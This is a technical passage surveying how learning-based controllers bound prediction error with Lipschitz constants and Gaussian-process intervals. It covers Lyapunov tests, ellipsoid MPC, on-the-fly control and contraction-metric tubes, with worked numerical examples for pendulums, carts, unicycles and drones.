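Let e(k) be the largest possible distance between the predicted and true states after k steps, and let w be the largest error of the model of f in a single step. The prediction evaluates f at slightly the wrong state, which adds an error of up to L·e(k), where L is the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the state. The model can also be wrong by w even at the right state. Together these give

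e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + w.

If the starting state is known exactly, e(k) is at most w(L^k − 1)/(L − 1), or kw when L = 1. The table gives this bound for w = 0.01.

| L | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 1.87 | 455 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

When L is above 1, making the model more accurate with better data adds relatively few steps to a plan. For example, if L = 1.2 and the plan can tolerate an error of 0.5, a one-step error bound of w = 0.01 allows 13 steps, and reducing w to 0.001 allows only 25.

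Lowering L helps far more, and a controller can do this by correcting deviations from the planned path. Suppose the state follows x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t), plus a small unknown part whose slope is negligible. If the controller sends a fixed list of commands, any gap between the actual and planned states grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. If it adds −0.3 times the gap to each command, the factor drops to 0.9.

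Overstating L also does more harm when predicting several steps ahead. In a static Lipschitz envelope, an L that is 10% too large shortens the distance that a reading certifies by about 9%. Over 20 steps, the same 10% error, from 1.2 to 1.32, raises the limit from 1.87 to 8.0.

GP methods have the same problem, with w equal to βσ at the predicted state, so many of them also need a Lipschitz constant. But their failure probability need not grow with the number of steps. If f lies within its interval at all states simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, a prediction that allows for the full interval at each step is also valid with probability 1 − δ.

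A model's error is a fixed function of the state and input, so treating one-step errors as independent and partly cancelling can understate the total error. A model that underestimates friction, for example, makes much the same mistake at every step, so the errors accumulate. With L = 1, twenty errors of 0.01 add up to 0.2 in the worst case, whereas twenty independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 give a total with a standard deviation of only 0.045.

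Many GP controllers nevertheless approximate the predicted state with a normal distribution. They use model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans several steps, carries out the first and plans again. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods have worked well on robots, but that most offer no proof that the system respects its constraints.

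### Tests that look only one step ahead

A controller can avoid long predictions if it finds a property that every step preserves. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use a Lyapunov function v for this. It is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If v decreases in one step from every state with v ≤ c, apart from the goal, then a system that starts in this region never leaves it and eventually settles at the goal. Control engineers call this a region of attraction.

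The GP enters only through the next state. If v has Lipschitz constant L_v, the next height lies within L_v·β·σ of the height at the predicted state. A computer can't check this at infinitely many states, so it uses a grid on which every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point, the upper bound on the next height must be below the current height by more than

(L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v)·τ,

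where L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the controller. This margin covers the states between grid points. With L_v = 1, L_f = 1.2, L_π = 2 and τ = 0.01, it is 0.046.

Very close to the goal, v is smaller than the margin, so no amount of data can make the test succeed there. The proof instead assumes that v decreases inside the initial safe set. The grid also becomes unmanageable as the number of state variables grows. Distance is the sum of the differences in each variable, so τ = 0.01 requires 10,000 grid points on a unit square and 1.6 billion on a four-dimensional cube. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest using a finer grid only where necessary.

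To gather data about f, the learner may take any action from inside the region if the upper bound on the next height is at most c. More data narrow the GP intervals, which can let the learner choose a better controller and a larger c. The paper proves that the learner explores fully up to a chosen accuracy, with a bound of the same form as SafeMDP's. The theorem assumes that the learner can reach every state in the region and is given a suitable v.

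In a 2017 simulation, the method trained a small neural network to balance a pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. But Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2, which they say gives a high-probability guarantee for each state separately, rather than for the whole region at once. They also gave up the exploration guarantee to make the algorithm practical.

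When a system only has to stay safe and need not settle anywhere, engineers use a barrier function b that is at least zero on the safe region. They require b after each step to be at least a fixed share of its current value, say 90%. For example, b might have a Lipschitz constant of 1, a current value of 1, and a value of 0.92 at the predicted next state. If the prediction is off by at most 0.01, b will be at least 0.91 and the step passes. The step fails if the error could reach 0.03, because b could then fall to 0.89. Either a Lipschitz envelope or a GP can provide the error bound.

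Finding b can be difficult. For a car approaching a wall, b has to subtract the braking distance from the distance to the wall. A car 5 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second will hit the wall if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second squared, because it needs 25 metres to stop. If the controller must also learn how the brakes behave, b depends on the unknown dynamics as well.

### Carrying a set of possible states forward

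*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) predicts several steps directly. For each step, the controller surrounds the predicted state with a new ellipsoid, a stretched ball that should contain the true state. The paper splits f into a known model and an unknown part g, which the GP learns.

With one state variable, and leaving aside the effect of the input on the error, the radius r of this region follows

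r(k+1) = (a + L_g)·r(k) + ½·M·r(k)² + βσ.

Here a is the size of the known model's slope after feedback, L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g, and M bounds how quickly the known model's slope changes. The squared term appears because the method replaces the curved model with a straight line at each step.

That term can make the prediction radius grow without bound even when feedback shrinks errors. For example, with a + L_g = 0.9, M = 1 and βσ = 0.01, the radius is 0.12 after 20 steps, but it passes 1 at step 47 and is nearly 7 by step 50. With βσ = 0.004, it never exceeds 0.055. Collecting more data can therefore keep a long-range prediction from becoming uselessly wide.

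A second version of the method bases its guarantee on the GP's assumptions and doesn't need L_g, a separate Lipschitz constant for the unknown part. It also replaces the GP mean with a linear approximation, and it uses bounds on how quickly the mean's gradient and σ can change. These bounds can be computed because the mean and σ are known functions.

The controller accepts a plan only if every ellipsoid satisfies the constraints and the last one fits inside the safe set. It carries out the first command and tries to plan again. If it finds no new plan, it continues with the old one and switches to a backup controller when that plan ends. There is therefore no need to prove that a new plan always exists.

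A longer plan lets the system travel farther before it returns, but also gives the prediction error more time to grow. In the 2019 pendulum simulations, a one-step plan kept exploration close to the safe set. A four-step plan gave the most information, and a five-step plan made the controller too cautious, especially when it had little data.

The team also simulated a cart that had to carry an upright pole to a target without letting it fall or overshooting the end of a rail. They compared their method with a GP controller that limited the estimated probability of breaking a constraint but had no guaranteed return plan. Each entry covers six repetitions of eight runs. The cost measures distance from the target in the last run, and lower is better.

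| Steps planned for performance | Rival: failures | Rival: cost | Koller and colleagues: failures | Koller and colleagues: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 282 | 0 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 164 | 0 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 153 | 0 | 163 |

Enforcing safety reduced performance a lot when the controller planned only 5 or 10 steps ahead for the task, and very little at 15. Koller and colleagues attribute the rival controller's failures at 15 steps to the lack of a fallback, so the comparison is better evidence about return plans than about GP intervals. They again fixed β at 2, and they designed the backup controller using the true equations of the cart and pole. The result might have been less clear-cut if the backup had been based on a wrong model.

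### When only the obstacles are unknown

Much of this difficulty disappears if the controller knows the dynamics and only has to learn where it is safe to go, a case Prajapat and colleagues studied in 2024. Their GP models the safety function, so errors don't accumulate along a planned path, and uncertainty about whether one place is safe doesn't make the robot's later position uncertain.

A known Lipschitz constant still helps, because applying SafeOpt's Lipschitz test to the GP's lower bounds can add a strip around the region that those bounds alone show to be safe. The robot then needs to measure only in that strip and at its inner edge, since reducing the uncertainty there is enough to prove full exploration.

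Their bound on the number of measurements has no factor for the number of states, unlike SafeMDP's. To reach accuracy ε, the robot needs at most the largest n for which

n / (β_n² γ_n) ≤ 8 / (ε² ln(1 + 1/λ)).

With B = 10, a noise scale of 0.1, δ = 0.01, ε = 0.1 and an information gain of at most 10, this is about 230,000 measurements. That number is imaginable, but still far too large for most robots.

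In 40 simulated runs with a wheeled robot in 2024, every version of the method explored the full safely reachable area without a violation, and the version that used L finished first. L helped less when the robot only had to reach a goal, because it was already measuring near the edge of the certified region. The GP intervals extended only √3 (about 1.7) standard deviations on each side. The team supplied the true L, so the runs don't test what happens when L is wrong.

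### Learning to steer from a single trajectory

Lipschitz bounds can be useful when a system changes suddenly and there is almost no data, such as when damage in mid-flight makes an aircraft's old model useless. In *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Smooth Systems from Limited Data*, Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues (2020) use only data from the trajectory the system is currently following. They assume that the state x changes at the rate f(x) + G(x)u, where f(x) is the rate without any input, G(x) determines the effect of the input u, and both f and G are unknown.

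Each measurement gives the total rate of change, which the method uses to narrow the ranges for f and G. Suppose the total is 2 when u = 1, and f is known to lie between 0.5 and 1. Then G must lie between 1 and 1.5. If u was zero in every measurement, the data give no information about G, so the controller has to vary its commands to learn how the system responds to them.

A Lipschitz envelope extends these ranges to other states. For the unicycle in the tests, one entry of G is the cosine of the heading, with an assumed Lipschitz constant of 1.1. If the method finds that this entry is 1 at some heading, the entry must be within 0.11 of 1 at a heading 0.1 radians away. Driving for one second at speed 1 on the new heading makes the position uncertain by up to 0.11 in the coordinate that this entry affects.

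The method predicts where the system can go by first finding a box that contains all possible motion during a short time step. It then uses the ranges of f and G over that box to calculate a tighter one. The time step must be short enough for the first box to exist. For example, suppose the rate of change could be as large as 1 + 5r anywhere within a distance r of the starting state. A step of 0.1 seconds needs a box with r = 0.2, since 0.1 × (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 0.2. For steps of 0.2 seconds or longer, no box is large enough.

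The shorter 2020 paper assumed exact measurements and short enough steps. *On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (Djeumou, Vinod and colleagues, 2020), a longer version, calculates a safe step length and allows bounded errors in the measured states and rates of change.

Partial knowledge of physics makes the boxes smaller. An engineer may know that a drone's position changes at exactly its velocity, or that a unicycle's motion depends on its heading but not its position. In the unicycle simulation, adding such facts made the predicted region visibly smaller. The unicycle is also a favourable case, because errors in its position don't affect its later motion, so they add up without compounding.

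### What the comparison with a GP controller measured

In the 2020 unicycle test, the controller had ten measurements from a random trajectory that led away from the target. It then reached the target in fewer steps than three other methods, one of which used a GP. In a drone simulation, it reached both a target height and a target horizontal speed, while the GP method did not reach the target speed. Djeumou and colleagues report that their method computed about a thousand times faster than the GP method. In their longer paper, which adds an aircraft and other competing methods, they report an advantage of three to five orders of magnitude and at least three times fewer interactions with the system.

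These results are weak evidence about GP safety bounds. The GP modelled the cost of the next step instead of the dynamics. The team left the GP's settings at the software's defaults, but gave the Lipschitz method facts about the physics and Lipschitz constants chosen for equations the team knew. For the drone, these constants were about 12% to 140% above the true slopes. The task was to reach a target, with no obstacles to avoid.

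The controller chooses the command with the lowest cost at either the best possible next state or one representative next state. The longer paper mentions a worst-case version as an option. The controller doesn't use its guaranteed boxes to rule out unsafe actions. For safety, a user would have to require the whole box to avoid every obstacle, and would also need a way to return to a safe state, since the controller plans only one step ahead.

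Planning only one step ahead keeps the effect of model errors small. If a state error of 1 can change the cost of a step by at most 1, then with w = 0.01 the predicted cost of the next step can be off by at most 0.01. Over 20 steps, the errors from the recursion can add up to a cost error of 10.2 when L = 1.2, or 1.2 when L = 0.9. The predicted cost of a long plan can therefore be much lower than its actual cost, even when the plan is safe.

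Djeumou et al. criticize GP methods for predicting reachable states because they need more data, give only probabilistic guarantees and can't use known facts about the physics. The last criticism doesn't apply to every GP method, since Koller et al. and Dubied et al. both build a known physical model into the prediction and use the GP only for whatever that model leaves out. Djeumou et al. acknowledge that their own predictions can be conservative.

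### The worst slope in every direction

Dubied and colleagues note that methods which predict boxes by interval arithmetic, or balls by Lipschitz continuity, are often so conservative that the predicted regions grow exponentially even when the system is linear and stable.

A box computed with interval arithmetic can grow even when the true error shrinks. Suppose friction makes a speed x change at the rate −0.5x, so an error in x shrinks to 37% of its size in two seconds. Interval arithmetic handles x and its rate of change separately. If x lies between −r and r, the rate lies between −0.5r and 0.5r, and a step of 0.1 seconds gives a range of at least ±1.05r. After 20 steps, or two seconds, the range has grown by a factor of at least 2.65. This happens even if the engineer knows the friction exactly, because the calculation ignores that a high speed always goes with strong braking.

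Balls have a similar problem. Consider a system with two state variables that follow

x₁(t+1) = 0.5·x₁(t) + x₂(t)

x₂(t+1) = 0.5·x₂(t).

All errors eventually die out, but an error in x₂ first feeds into x₁, so the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance is 1.21. With a one-step error of at most 0.01, the recursion gives an error bound of 2.0 after 20 steps, although the true error can never exceed about 0.053.

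Measuring distance differently solves most of this problem, even with the same data and system. If differences in x₂ count four times as much as differences in x₁, every step shrinks distances to at most 64% of their previous size. A one-step error now counts as up to 0.04, but the accumulated error stays below 0.04/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.11.

### A tube that stops growing

Dubied and colleagues apply this idea to nonlinear systems. Before the system starts, a computer searches for a distance measure and a feedback rule under which any two nearby trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least ρ. The distance measure, which they call a contraction metric, can vary from state to state. Around each planned path, the controller then predicts a tube of size s that changes at the rate

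ds/dt = −(ρ − K)·s + (GP error allowance) + (disturbance allowance).

The allowance for GP error is proportional to βσ at the planned state. The true state may be elsewhere in the tube, where the GP's error could differ, and K accounts for that difference. K comes from a bound on the slope of the unknown function, so this method also needs a Lipschitz-type constant.

If ρ is larger than K, the tube's size stays bounded. With ρ = 1, K = 0.4 and allowances that add up to 0.03, a tube that starts smaller than 0.03/(1 − 0.4) = 0.05 never exceeds that size. If K were 1.2, the tube would grow exponentially.

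An engineer could derive the slope limit K from the norm bound B, but the result may be far too large. In the earlier example with B = 10 and a length scale of 0.5, the limit was 20, and few feedback rules pull trajectories together that fast. The method also can't be used if the search for a suitable distance measure fails.

Dubied and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with six state variables flying over a hill, where the unknown function was the extra lift near the ground. They compared their tube with an earlier method that, like Koller and colleagues' controller, predicts ellipsoids from linearized dynamics. The ellipsoids diverged after about one second because linearization errors accumulated, while the new tube stayed bounded over the plan's full 7.5 seconds. The team assumed β = 3 and took the slope limits from the true function, so the constants again came from information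 that a real drone's engineer would lack.

The controller can also learn during the flight, but a plan that was safe before an update may then no longer pass the safety check. Suppose the unknown force at some state lies between 0.1 and 0.5 according to an early GP, and between 0.3 and 0.6 after more data. The second interval is narrower, but it includes values above 0.5, which the first excluded. Dubied and colleagues keep several GPs and, as in SafeOpt, use the overlap of their intervals, here 0.3 to 0.5. They also let the planner mix the GPs' means, so that the prediction behind the previous plan remains available. With these two changes, they prove that, with a probability the user chooses, the controller can always find a new plan and respects its constraints.

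Learning in flight brought the simulated drone to its target region 6% sooner and lowered its tracking cost by 9%. These gains are modest, perhaps because the 52 measurements made beforehand already covered the start, the goal and the open air well. To keep the computing time fixed, the team limited the controller to ten GPs with at most 200 measurements each.

### Simulating whole functions

All these predictions allow the unknown function f to change between steps. If the predicted region covers the same state at steps 3 and 9, the calculation can assume one value of f there at step 3 and another at step 9, even for the same input. The real f has only one value at each state and input, so some paths in the region are impossible.

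A controller can exclude paths that switch from one function to another by drawing complete functions from the GP and simulating the whole plan under each one. The errors along each simulated path then grow only as fast as its function makes them grow. The spread of the paths can be much narrower than a tube.

The true f is almost certainly not among the sampled functions, so at least one of them has to come close to it, which can take a very large number of draws. Suppose the unknown part of f has six independent coefficients, and a draw has a one-in-ten chance of being close enough in each. On average, it takes a million draws to find one that is close enough in all six. Dubied and colleagues count sampling among the approaches that have largely lacked guarantees that constraints will be satisfied.

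A weaker guarantee is that the draws cover f with a chosen probability if f comes from the same distribution. The theorem that Tokmak and colleagues used for this guarantee still required 674 draws to cover 1,000 inputs in a single trial. A controller that replans every 0.15 seconds, as in the drone simulation, would have to simulate all 674 over 50 steps for each plan it considers.
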